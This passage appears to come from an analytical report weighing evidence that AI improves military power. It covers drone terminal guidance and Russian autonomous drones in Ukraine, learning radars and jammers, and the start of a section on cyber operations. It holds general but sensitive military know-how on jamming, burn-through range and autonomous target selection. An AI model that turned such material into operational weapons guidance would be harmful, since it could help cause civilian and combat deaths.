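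If each drone hits with probability p, one hit takes 1/p drones on average. The chance that at least one of n drones hits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, if each drone's chance does not depend on what happened to the others. The same study reports a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots without the software, so the table includes these pilots.

| Success rate | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for at least a 90% chance of a hit |
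|---|---|---|
| 15% (without autonomous navigation) | 6.7 | 15 |
| 40% (skilled pilots, without it) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% (with autonomous navigation) | 1.3 | 2 |

This roughly fits what the interviewees said, that one or two drones per target can often do what used to take eight or nine. In real fighting, the jammer or bank of fog that stops the first drone will often stop the second, so an army that wants to be nearly certain of a hit probably needs more drones than the last column shows.

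The interviews may overstate the effect for several reasons, one of which appears in the table. If commanders gave the new equipment to their better crews first, part of the jump from 15 to 75 per cent comes from the difference between crews, and a skilled pilot gains less than a factor of two. Crews' results do vary widely. Ukraine's air force reviewed more than 300 crews that fly interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, and found that 170 had not shot down any Russian attack drones in a year, according to Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році*.

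The choice of targets could have a similar effect. Terminal guidance works best against large objects such as tanks and artillery. But of the 819,737 drone hits that Ukraine confirmed on video in 2025, nearly 240,000 were on soldiers and about 91,000 on vehicles, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). A success rate for attacks on vehicles may be a poor guide to attacks on two men in a tree line. The confirmed hits can't be converted into a success rate, because Ukraine's figures do not include the number of launches.

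The interviewees may also have been counting different flights, with the high figure covering only locked-on attacks and the low one covering all launches. A pilot uses the lock only after the drone has survived the trip and the target is in view. If, for example, six drones in ten got that far and 75 per cent of those hit, only 45 per cent of all launches would succeed.

The definition of a hit is also loose. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point. The drone will probably hit the tank, but perhaps not where the armour is thin, so an army may need several hits to destroy one. Some of the people who supplied the figures also sell the product. Their agreement with each other is some evidence that the figures are right, but it can't replace a count of flights.

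Even the study's summary gives a more cautious estimate than its figures do. In the summary, attacks are three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting success rate of 20 per cent but not 10 or 15 per cent.

A newer test gives some independent support. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that in 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, tested guidance modules from seven companies under the same rules. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in up to three attempts.

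A module that hits 75 per cent of the time has about an 84 per cent chance of passing such a test, so about six passes out of seven would be expected if the CSIS figure is right. But a module that hits only 60 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of passing, and at least six of seven such modules would pass in nearly one trial out of four. The trial had too few attempts to distinguish the two rates. RBC-Ukraine mentions no jamming, smoke or decoys, and the trial had no group of ordinary pilots for comparison.

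Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". A hit rate that starts at 15 per cent can rise at most 6.7 times, so he can hardly have meant the hit rate. Larger gains would have to come from other sources, such as one person controlling many drones at once, which depends on orchestration software and on coordination that no army has yet mastered.

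A two- or threefold improvement seems easier to defend than a fivefold one. That would still be a large gain for a part that costs less than $100, and it is enough to support premise 1 for small drones in a land war. But the gain is only against jamming, and an enemy has other ways to counter drones.

### What the two armies use in late 2026

Terminal guidance has spread quickly from a small base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, still judged that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

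UNIAN reports that many Ukrainian drones had a target lock by August 2026, and NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone by October. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Ukraine's Khartiia brigade has described another model, the Bumblebee, which can work with or without a pilot and under jamming. It comes from Swift Beat, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

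The share of Ukrainian attacks that rely on such software is unknown. The defence ministry says AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold this year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, but neither this report nor RBC-Ukraine's gives a starting number. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Сили оборони України з початку року уразили понад 2 млн ворожих цілей* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 2 million targets between January and November, or nearly 190,000 a month. If AI-guided hits had grown from 1,000 a month to 10,000, they would still be only about a twentieth of the monthly total.

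In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, Kakissis (2026) reports Azhnyuk's estimate that Ukraine will build 7 million FPV drones this year. Dividing the 2 million hits by that figure would not give a success rate, because some Ukrainian drones drop bombs and come back to hit several targets, and others end up in storage or training.

Russia has gone further in letting software select the target. Its best-known example is the V2U, a small winged drone that searches for targets on its own. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) reports that early V2Us carried a modem that let a pilot take control through the Ukrainian mobile phone network. In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, said he had now examined three captured V2Us that had no modem or any other link. He warned that such a drone could fly along a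 road or railway looking for something to attack, and said some had already attacked crowds at a market. According to Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025), he had reported a reconnaissance version on every sector of the front a month earlier, and wondered whether it would work with the attack version.

Ukrainian military intelligence believes that the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Russia has since put the same kind of navigation on the Geran, the long-range attack drone it launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes how this makes the Geran less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.

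Another Russian drone, the Molniya, now has a version with a camera and a computer but no antenna. It follows a programmed route and then looks for a target. Russian forces reportedly use it widely around the southern city of Zaporizhzhia (Mediafax, *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*).

Defenders can still stop these drones. Ukrainian crews have shot down V2Us with interceptor drones, and a video accompanying Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* shows one case. Telegraf calls interceptors the only effective answer so far, and a cheap one. The V2U's low speed, 60 to 100 kilometres an hour, makes it easier to intercept. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Russian drones that lost their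 way over the city in December 2026 were striking wherever they happened to be. In that article, Beskrestnov says electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. The drones still miss their intended targets, but in a city of about three million people that is only a partial success for the defenders.

Much of what outsiders know about Russian AI drones comes from Beskrestnov, who studies their wreckage. Wreckage is good evidence of what a drone carries but poor evidence of how often such drones find and hit something, because the successful ones leave much less to examine.

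In their mid-2026 CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande judged that nobody had yet fielded full onboard autonomy and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. By full autonomy they meant a system that can take a goal from a person, plan its own route, find and identify the target and choose how to strike it. Yet later in the paper they describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" means something weaker than "full onboard autonomy". People still set the route in advance for the Molniya without a radio, but its software then selects and attacks a target without them. That is enough to make it an autonomous weapon system under US policy.

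Beskrestnov said in June 2026 that cameras able to find and track a target were no longer unusual, but that autonomous target selection was still in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*.

### Weather, decoys and mistaken targets

Fog, heavy rain, snow and darkness all make a camera less useful, though thermal cameras help at night. Bad weather grounds both software-guided and human-piloted FPV drones, because both depend on the camera, so the software keeps most of its relative advantage. Map matching does lose ground to satellite navigation in bad weather, because satellite signals pass through fog and cloud that block a camera's view of the ground.

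Moving targets are a weaker objection to autonomous drones than they might seem. A computer on board the drone has less trouble following a swerving truck than a pilot who sees everything two seconds late. Two Ukrainian systems can follow vehicles moving at 64 and 80 kilometres an hour, according to CSIS, which relied on their makers for much of this information. The trial of seven companies also used a moving target.

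The CSIS study gives two answers on whether decoys and camouflage fool target recognition software. It lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the things that confuse the software as well as people, but its summary also says the software can see through decoys that fool the human eye. Both may be true at different times, because developers retrain their software on recent footage and the enemy changes its decoys, so the result depends on which side adapted last.

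How easily a drone can be fooled also depends on who selects the target. If a person selects it and the drone then locks on, the enemy has to fool that person, who may know from other reports where a tank should be. If software selects the target and the drone has no radio link, nobody can correct a mistake. In Zaporizhzhia, people have covered the gas tanks at fuel stations with plastic sheets set at different angles to mislead the drones' cameras, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*.

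A Russian drone exploded near a fuel station on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the operators had sent the drone towards the fuel station and left the final choice of target to the software. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building on the way and blew up nearby, so its target recognition may have worked as intended. The attack shows that Russia is willing to use such drones, but it is also evidence against their reliability.

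An expert quoted by UNN warned that a drone flying autonomously for 200 kilometres could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that people select the targets for the company's drones, which Azhnyuk compared to calculators. Azhnyuk also argued that Ukraine would lose if it refused to let AI make decisions while Russia did not. Molfar Intelligence Institute describes a harsher Russian logic, in which enough cheap drones make up for software that is wrong even a quarter of the time. That may be true for an attacker who does not care whom the misdirected drones kill, but an army with its own soldiers or a friendly population in the area has to be more careful about errors.

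The drone's small onboard computer limits all of these functions, and the drone most needs autonomy when it cannot connect to a larger computer. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the drone guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* in 2025 that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without making one that people could be sure of.

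Other Ukrainian developers get round the problem with small models that each do one narrow job, such as finding vehicles in images from a particular type of camera. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly. However, they can do little beyond what they were trained for, so a model that identifies trucks very well may be unable to detect that a truck is carrying prisoners.

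### Whether the evidence covers a war in the Pacific

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the land war in Ukraine, where the two armies are only a few kilometres apart. American planners worry most about a war over Taiwan, where the distances are much longer. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and the American bases on Guam are some 2,700 kilometres away. Small FPV drones could attack landing craft and troops on a beach, where the Ukrainian experience probably applies fairly well, but they could not cross the strait on their own batteries.

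The evidence on longer flights is thinner. The American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine in 2024, first against seven powerful jammers at once and then on a mission. Ukrainian troops launched it from 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres, where it found a Russian air defence battery for rocket artillery to strike. This account comes from CSIS's conversations with the company. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone has attacked oil refineries more than 1,250 kilometres away and reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on refineries. However, it is not fully autonomous, because a person usually steers its final approach.

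Those flights also crossed land, where a camera could match roads, rivers and fields. Open water looks much the same everywhere and changes from minute to minute, so a drone over the sea would have to rely on its motion sensors until it reached an island or a coast, and its position error would grow along the way. Some expensive missiles navigate by the stars, but this works only with a clear view of the sky.

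*Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) takes up the objection that the Pacific lacks landmarks. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who advocates autonomous weapons and heads a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, replies that critics forget about jamming, the shortage of trained operators and the value of robots for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. These are good reasons to want autonomy in the Pacific, but they don't explain how a camera would find its position over water. He expects new sensors, including some that navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, but thinks they are more than five years away.

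Ships are a further problem because they move. Suppose a drone that flies at 180 kilometres an hour sets out for a warship 900 kilometres away. The flight takes five hours. In that time a ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 280 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle about the size of the United Kingdom. Either the drone receives an updated position over a link that the enemy can jam, or it has to search an area far larger than its camera can cover. Many drones could cover more of the area, but they would have to exchange messages to divide up the search.

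Once a drone gets close, a ship may be easier to recognise than a tank under trees, because it is large, warm and surrounded by flat water. But a warship generates far more electrical power for jammers than a truck does, and it carries guns, missiles and decoys. Ukraine's explosive boats have sunk or damaged several Russian warships in the Black Sea, mostly with a human pilot steering by satellite link. Autonomy for boats and submarines is less developed than autonomy for aircraft, and CSIS lists it among the major challenges still facing developers.

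## Radars and jammers that learn during a fight

Onboard software reduces a drone's need for radio, but it can't do the same for radars and jammers, which work only by sending and receiving radio energy. For them, premise 1 requires AI to get better results from the same transmitters and antennas against an enemy who keeps changing its own signals.

### Signals that nobody has recorded

A threat library helps only against signals that somebody has already recorded. The same problem existed in the Vietnam War, when American aircraft carried the Shrike, a missile that homed in on enemy radars. According to The War Zone's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves*, each missile's seeker covered only the radar bands chosen for it in advance. The missile was useless against a radar on any other band, so a North Vietnamese crew might survive if it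 could shift its radar's frequency far enough. The US Navy ended up with ten variants, and aircraft carried a mixture in the hope that one would cover the right band.

Programmable radars make this gap easier to exploit, because a mode that a country saves for war may exist only as a setting in the radar's software until the first day of fighting. But crews cannot practise with a reserved mode on the air, and the surprise starts to wear off the first time they use it, because the opponent begins recording the signal. The mode's value therefore depends on how long the opponent takes to find a countermeasure. The War Zone points out that American units at the front stay vulnerable until specialists on the ground have developed one. The US Air Force has only two RC-135Us, the aircraft it specially equips to study enemy radars.

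AI could help these specialists sort recordings and draft responses. It could also run on the aircraft and work out a response during the flight. John Casey, an Air Force electronic warfare officer whose essay is discussed in The War Zone, expects the help for specialists to arrive sooner and calls adaptation in flight the "holy grail".

### The cognitive loop and its mirror image

Software for cognitive electronic warfare repeats a cycle of six steps. An adaptive radar repeats the same cycle with the opposite aim.

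| Step | Jammer on an aircraft | Adaptive radar |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Picks out the radar's pulses from all the other signals | Receives echoes mixed with jamming |
| Classify | Estimates what the radar is doing, such as searching or tracking | Estimates the type of jamming and which frequencies it covers |
| Choose | Selects noise, false echoes or silence | Selects a frequency and a pulse shape |
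| Act | Transmits the response | Transmits the next pulses |
| Assess | Looks for changes in the radar's behaviour | Checks whether the echoes are clearer |
| Learn | Updates its estimate of how well that response works | Updates its estimate of how well those pulses work |

Suppose an aircraft's jamming software cannot identify a radar. It may still detect that the pulses have become more frequent and that the beam now stays on the aircraft, both signs that the radar has switched from searching to tracking. The software tries a response, such as false echoes. If the radar goes back to searching, the software gives that response a higher rating. If nothing changes, it tries another.

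The engineer Simon Haykin described the radar's version of the loop in 2006. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, describes later proposals for radars that balance exploration (trying new responses) against exploitation (repeating the ones that have worked). Exploration is dangerous in combat because an aircraft remains exposed while its jammer tries a response that works poorly.

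The assessment step is much easier for the radar, because its own receiver shows whether the echo has become clearer. The jammer's software cannot see the enemy's screen, so it has to estimate the jamming's effect from outside.

### A game with three frequencies

A simple game shows how much learning can help. On each pulse, a radar uses one of three frequencies, A, B or C, and a jammer covers one of them, with neither side knowing the other's choice beforehand. If the choices match, the jamming hides the target. Otherwise, the radar gets a clean echo. A jammer that guesses at random will match one pulse in three on average.

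If the radar uses A for 60 per cent of its pulses, a jammer that counts past pulses will soon cover A all the time and spoil that 60 per cent. If the radar instead cycles through A, B and C in a fixed order, counting doesn't help because the radar uses each equally often, but software that tracks the order can spoil every pulse.

The radar's best reply is to choose at random, with equal chances. The jammer then matches one pulse in three whatever it does, however many past pulses it has recorded. Against a predictable radar, learning can raise the jammer's success rate from a third to 100 per cent. Random choice needs no AI, and for decades engineers have built radars that change frequency unpredictably.

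A jammer can be predictable too. If it always covers the frequency the radar uses most, a learning radar can exploit this by moving elsewhere. Two good learners therefore push each other towards choosing at random, after which neither can gain more by learning. Extra frequencies help the radar. With ten to choose from, it loses only one pulse in ten to a jammer that covers one at a time.

In practice, some frequencies usually work better than others. If a clean echo is worth 1 on A but only 0.8 on B or C, the best mix uses A for about 29 per cent of pulses and B and C for about 36 per cent each. The radar uses its best frequency least because jamming there would do the most harm. Software can help work out such a mix and update it as conditions change.

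Learning also takes time. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, simulated a radar that learned to avoid a jammer in a more complicated version of this game. The radar had three frequencies and divided each pulse into four parts, which gave it 81 possible patterns. The jammer followed one of three scripted rules. The table shows how many pulses two kinds of learning software needed before the echo was consistently about twice as strong as the jamming and noise combined. The times assume the simulated radar's rate of 1,000 pulses a second.

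| How the jammer chose its frequencies | Software that models the opponent | Standard deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds that never changed | 8 pulses (under 0.01 seconds) | 40,000 pulses (40 seconds) |
| A fixed rule based on the radar's last two pulses | 1,200 pulses (about 1 second) | 200,000 pulses (over 3 minutes) |
| A similar rule with some randomness | 2,200 pulses (about 2 seconds) | 1.2 million pulses (20 minutes) |

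An aircraft at 900 kilometres an hour covers 300 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the slowest result would come too late for most air battles. The faster software had a large advantage because its designers assumed, correctly in the simulation, that the jammer followed a fixed rule based on recent pulses. An enemy who changed the rule every few minutes could prevent the slower program from ever catching up. The faster one might recover in seconds, but only if it could detect the change and discard what it had learned.

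The simple game also assumes that both sides choose at the same moment, but a real jammer can wait for the pulse to arrive. Liu and colleagues say modern jammers can identify a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds, much less time than a pulse usually lasts. This is one reason for a radar to change frequency within a pulse. At this timescale, the speed of the electronics matters more than learning.

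### What power and distance still decide

Even on a clear frequency, a radar may not find an aircraft that is too far away. When the aircraft carries its own jammer, its echo weakens faster with distance than the jamming does, which limits the range at which the radar can find it. *Electromagnetic Attack*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course text, explains that the ratio of echo to jamming at the radar is proportional to 1/R², where R is the distance to the aircraft.

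Signal processing improves this ratio, for instance by adding up the echoes of many pulses. Engineers call the factor of improvement the processing gain, G. After processing,

echo / jamming = k × G / R²

where k depends on the power of the two transmitters, the radar's antenna and how strongly the aircraft reflects radar energy. The radar can see through the jamming once the ratio reaches a certain fixed level. Solving for R shows that the distance at which this happens, the burn-through range, grows with the square root of G.

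Suppose the burn-through range is 20 kilometres. Doubling the processing gain multiplies the range by √2, to about 28 kilometres, and a tenfold gain multiplies it by √10, to about 63 kilometres. Against an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour, the defenders get about half a minute of extra warning in the first case and nearly three minutes in the second, which could be enough to save a missile battery. But a tenfold gain from new software is a lot to expect in a good modern radar, because engineers have been improving signal processing for decades.

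Changes in hardware have effects of the same size. An antenna twice as wide and twice as high concentrates the radar's power four times as much, which doubles the burn-through range. An aircraft that reflects a hundredth as much radar energy cuts that range to a tenth, or 2 kilometres in this example, if its jammer stays the same. If the jammer is on a separate aircraft that stays farther away, the radar gains less from software because its range grows only with the fourth root of the processing gain. Doubling that gain adds 19 per cent to the range, and multiplying it by ten adds 78 per cent.

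Software can also help the jammer. According to the U.S. Air Force Academy text, jamming power has an effect only if it falls inside the band that the radar's receiver is using. A jammer that spreads its power evenly over ten frequencies therefore wastes nine-tenths of it. If software finds the radar's frequency and puts all the power there, the effect is the same as making the transmitter ten times as powerful, and the burn-through range drops from 20 kilometres to about 6.

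Better aim is probably one of the largest gains AI can offer a jammer, but the gain stops growing once all the jammer's power is on the right frequency. It also depends on the radar being predictable. If the radar picks one of the ten frequencies at random and the jammer has to commit to one beforehand, the jammer will cover the right one only a tenth of the time.

A jammer can avoid part of the work of guessing a radar's signal by recording the pulse and sending back copies. The radar's processing then strengthens the copies along with the real echo, so the radar loses much of its processing gain over the jammer. Software can change the range at which each side succeeds, sometimes by a lot, but the outcome still depends on transmitter power, distance and antenna size.

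### Learning against simulated opponents

Most published evidence on learning radars and jammers comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on what the simulated opponent could do.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Hybrid Neural–Polynomial Deep Q-Network for Switching-Aware Spectrum Selection*, used real recordings of jamming on eight radio channels to evaluate a learning program. The program had to avoid the jammed channel without switching more often than necessary. The jammer could not react and followed a script, either sweeping through the channels in order or jumping between them at random.

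When the jammer swept across channels, a simple rule scored 98.6 points, the best possible result, while the learning program averaged between 95.1 and 96.7 points in three settings. Pan and colleagues stress that this was not an equal contest, because the rule already had the starting channel and direction of the sweep and the program did not. When the jammer moved at random, they found no clear difference between the program and a rule that reacts when interference crosses a threshold. The sweeping test suggests that an air force with good intelligence on an enemy jammer should build that knowledge into a simple rule instead of leaving a program to learn it.

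Good results against a scripted opponent may also be misleading. According to *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), software trained on the assumption that the jammer does not react to the transmitter fails when a sophisticated jammer adapts.

Some researchers have therefore simulated opponents that can learn. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, 2026) describes a jammer that learns to disrupt a radio link without being too easy to detect. The two ends of the link change frequency when the receiver detects jamming. The jammer was 33 per cent more effective than an earlier learning jammer and 67 per cent stealthier. The researchers also built a detector that sorts unfamiliar kinds of jamming into new classes as they appear. Against this jammer, its accuracy was 20 per cent higher than that of the methods they compared it with.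 These results do not show whether attack or defence would gain more in a war.

*From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a contest between equals. It adapts the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A simulated radar and a simulated jammer took turns learning. When one side won more than 55 per cent of 100 rounds, the researchers saved that version and trained the other side against it. This produced seven versions of each, from weak to strong.

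A radar that trained against the weakest of these jammers eventually detected its target with a probability of about 0.86. Against the strongest jammer, a radar using the best of the four learning methods that Xie and colleagues compared reached only about 0.56. In a separate run, they introduced stronger jammers one after another. The radar's performance fell each time, then recovered to a lower peak than before.

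The researchers also ran the trained programs on real radio equipment in a laboratory, using their strongest radar and only the fifth of the seven jammers. Both sides had finished training beforehand. The detection probability stayed above 0.63 in every condition. The test shows that such software can control real equipment, but it is weaker evidence about how a radar would perform against an enemy that keeps learning during the fight.

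For radars and jammers, the simulations only partly support premise 1. Learning helps a lot against an opponent that follows a rule, but less against one that also learns. A rival great power would probably have learning systems of its own, so a large lead would have to come from faster learning, better intelligence or better hardware.

### What armed forces have built

The American effort began well before the current AI boom. In July 2012 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked companies for ways to counter programmable radars with unknown behaviour, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). For the programme, called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), DARPA wanted software that could isolate an unknown radar's signal, work out what threat it posed, produce a response and judge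 whether the response worked, all during the mission. The software also had to work on existing aircraft without extensive changes to their radio hardware.

A related programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), applied the same idea to enemy radio links. According to DARPA's *BLADE* page, the programme aimed to replace slow manual laboratory work with systems that adapt in the field. DARPA manager Paul Tilghman told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that such systems would characterise an enemy system and devise a countermeasure in real time.

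For ARC's second phase, Exelis received a subcontract worth up to $15.6 million to run software from Leidos on its own EW equipment in a test rig. ASDNews' *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats* (2015) describes this as a "loop" test, which normally means real equipment facing simulated signals. In November 2016 DARPA gave BAE Systems another $13.3 million for ARC, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016). Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* reports that BAE's programme manager said the company would next test the technology against the most advanced American radars. That test would use real radars, but it would resemble war only if their crews were free to improvise.

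The later history is harder to follow because the armed forces keep most of the details secret. In 2018 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to develop machine-learning software for the EA-18G Growler, its main jamming aircraft. In 2021 the Air Force took F-15 fighters with a new digital EW system, EPAWSS, to the Northern Edge exercise in Alaska. A digital system is easier to update, but it does not necessarily learn in flight. Exercises are imperfect tests because organisers usually plan much of what the opposing side does, and foreign intelligence services may be listening.

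Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* reports that the Navy's ships have a system that its maker, Lockheed Martin, says is designed to deal with adaptive radars, which change their behaviour. The company's description does not include any measure of how well the system works against them.

Fitting new software can be slow too. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in *Regaining EMS Superiority Through New Technologies* (2021) that adding a new sensor or countermeasure to a modern American ship or aircraft can take years because the existing systems are tightly integrated. He recommended cognitive systems to speed this up, and AI-assisted reprogramming for equipment that cannot yet adapt in real time.

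Other countries have similar projects. UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* reports that Britain's Royal Air Force is using AI on EW data to support commanders' decisions in a project called DEEP THOUGHT. This is closer to a tool for analysts than to a jammer that learns in flight. India is developing a vehicle-mounted jammer to disrupt radios that use AI to change frequency. The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios* reports that the laboratory in charge is still looking for industrial partners.

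Chinese engineers make a larger claim, that combining AI with the physics of radio waves could give China faster and more resilient radars and communications than any now in service. For example, AI could predict the best frequencies for long-range radio hours ahead, even during solar storms or electronic attacks. Chen describes their paper, published in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation* on 29 April 2026, in the South China Morning Post article *‘New form of war’*. The lead author, Li Fukai, is a senior engineer, and the team comes from two leading defence research institutes.

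That example is plausible, partly because solar storms do not respond to a forecaster's methods as an enemy would. The broader promise concerns what could be built, and Li and colleagues report no test of it against an opponent, whether simulated, scripted or free to choose its own moves. They belong to institutes that work on national defence programmes, so they may know of results they cannot publish, but they also have a professional interest in the technology.

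### Feedback, training data and exposure

One of the main objections to learning jammers is that they often cannot detect whether their jamming has worked. Detecting this is easier in the simulations than it would be in war. Xie and colleagues trained their jammer on the radar's own detection probability, which a real enemy would not share. Aissou and colleagues assumed that the jammer could intercept the receiver's messages confirming whether data had arrived.

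DARPA's answer was to judge success by changes that a receiver can observe over the air. A radar that loses its target may go back to searching, and a drone whose control link fails may stop or turn round. Software can often learn from such clues, but misreading them slows it down. If it misreads a fraction e of its results at random, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many attempts to tell a good response from a slightly worse one. That is about six times as many attempts if it misreads 30 per cent of the results, and 25 times as many if it misreads 40 per cent.

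An enemy can also cause such mistakes deliberately. A radar crew might keep its beam pointed at an aircraft it can no longer see, or switch modes as if the jamming had worked. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulated examples, the radar sent a decoy pulse on one frequency and then a real pulse on another. The jammer copied the decoy, and the radar still found the target.

A second difficulty is the shortage of wartime signals for training. Software can practise on a simulated enemy instead, but the simulation contains only what intelligence officers know or guess about that enemy. Small changes in the input can also make even a well-trained network perform much worse, according to *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025).

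There is some evidence against this objection. Pan and colleagues trained their program on recordings made at a distance of 20 centimetres, then tested it on recordings made at 40 centimetres and on others with about a third of the jamming power. The average score fell by less than two points from nearly 100. But the jammer behaved as it had in training, and the conditions changed much less than they would between a laboratory and a battlefield. Real signals become plentiful once a war begins, so the objection applies most strongly to the opening days, which is also when an enemy would use its reserved modes.

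Finally, a jammer or radar reveals its position when it transmits, however good its software is. Clark, who favours cognitive EW, told Congress that AI could make powerful radios and search radars highly adaptable, but that they would still be a poor choice against China, which can spread many passive receivers across the area where it expects to fight. Learning may make a jammer or radar easier to locate, because the software has to transmit to test its responses.

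Software could reduce the exposure by limiting transmissions to when they are necessary and to fewer frequencies. Clark also suggests small, cheap, unmanned jammers that operate close to the enemy. At short range they need far less power, and losing one matters much less than losing a piloted aircraft. However, small jammers that combine their signals need secure links, which the enemy can also try to jam.

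### Three recent conflicts

Combat should be the best test of learning radars and jammers because opponents are free to adapt, but governments announce successes, hide failures and say little about how their equipment works.

India and Pakistan both claimed success in electronic warfare after their fighting in May 2025. India's government said its air force had bypassed and jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and completed its first strikes in 23 minutes. Pakistani officials said their forces had disrupted Indian systems, but Indian officials disputed this. Pakistan also claimed to have shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted some losses without giving a number. India had reportedly underestimated the range of Pakistan's Chinese-made missiles, which could explain some of these losses even if Pakistan had no advantage in electronic warfare. Neither government's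 claims about jamming provide evidence that AI played a part.

The American operation in Venezuela on 3 January 2026 was more one-sided. More than 150 aircraft took part in the raid on Caracas that captured President Nicolás Maduro, and the United States lost none of them. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly listed the EA-18G among the aircraft involved. American forces also bombed air defence sites and had the advantage of surprise, so it is unclear how much the jamming contributed. It is also unclear from Caine's account whether any jammer used AI. Venezuela had only a few hours to adapt, and its air defences were much weaker than China's or Russia's.

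The best-known use of AI in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was Palantir's Maven system, which helped American forces process targets. This is evidence about command software, not about radars or jammers. Chen writes, without giving a source, that Iranian air defences exploited weaknesses in American EW systems and that even the F-35 stealth fighter suffered losses. If this is true, a much weaker country found gaps in some of the most advanced EW equipment in service. AI's part in either side's EW remains undocumented.

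## AI-assisted cyber operations in war

A cyber operation uses software to enter, spy on or disrupt an enemy's computers. A jammer's effect on a radar depends on its power and distance, but attackers who control the radar's computer can shut the radar down from another continent, and it may stay broken after they leave. To gain that control, they need a flaw in that particular system and a way to reach it. For cyber operations, premise 1 means that AI finds and exploits such openings much faster or more often than people do, even while defenders try to stop it.

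### Why analysts join cyber to electronic warfare

A modern radar, radio or satellite terminal is largely a computer with an antenna, so a signal that enters through the antenna can deliver data as well as noise. In *Mobilizing for the ‘invisible war’*, a 2025 opinion article, Clark writes that nearly all information now travels through the air at some point, and that an antenna is becoming the fastest way into an opponent's network. This route matters most for military networks that have no connection to the public internet.

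Cyber attacks and EW also have similar military uses, since both can blind sensors or cut headquarters off from its units without explosives. Suppose an air force wants a missile battery out of action for twenty minutes while its bombers fly past. It could jam the battery's radar, corrupt the data the crew relies on, or bomb the battery. Bombing leaves wreckage that a satellite can photograph, but after jamming or a cyber attack the battery looks unharmed, and the pilots have to trust that it is not working.

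### A stock of effects that work once

Clark argues that China can watch American forces for years in peacetime, with military and commercial sensors, and learn where they are and how they behave, so that it can aim its missiles quickly when a war begins. He wants the United States to use decoys, jamming, false messages and intrusions by radio to keep Chinese planners unsure of what their sensors show.

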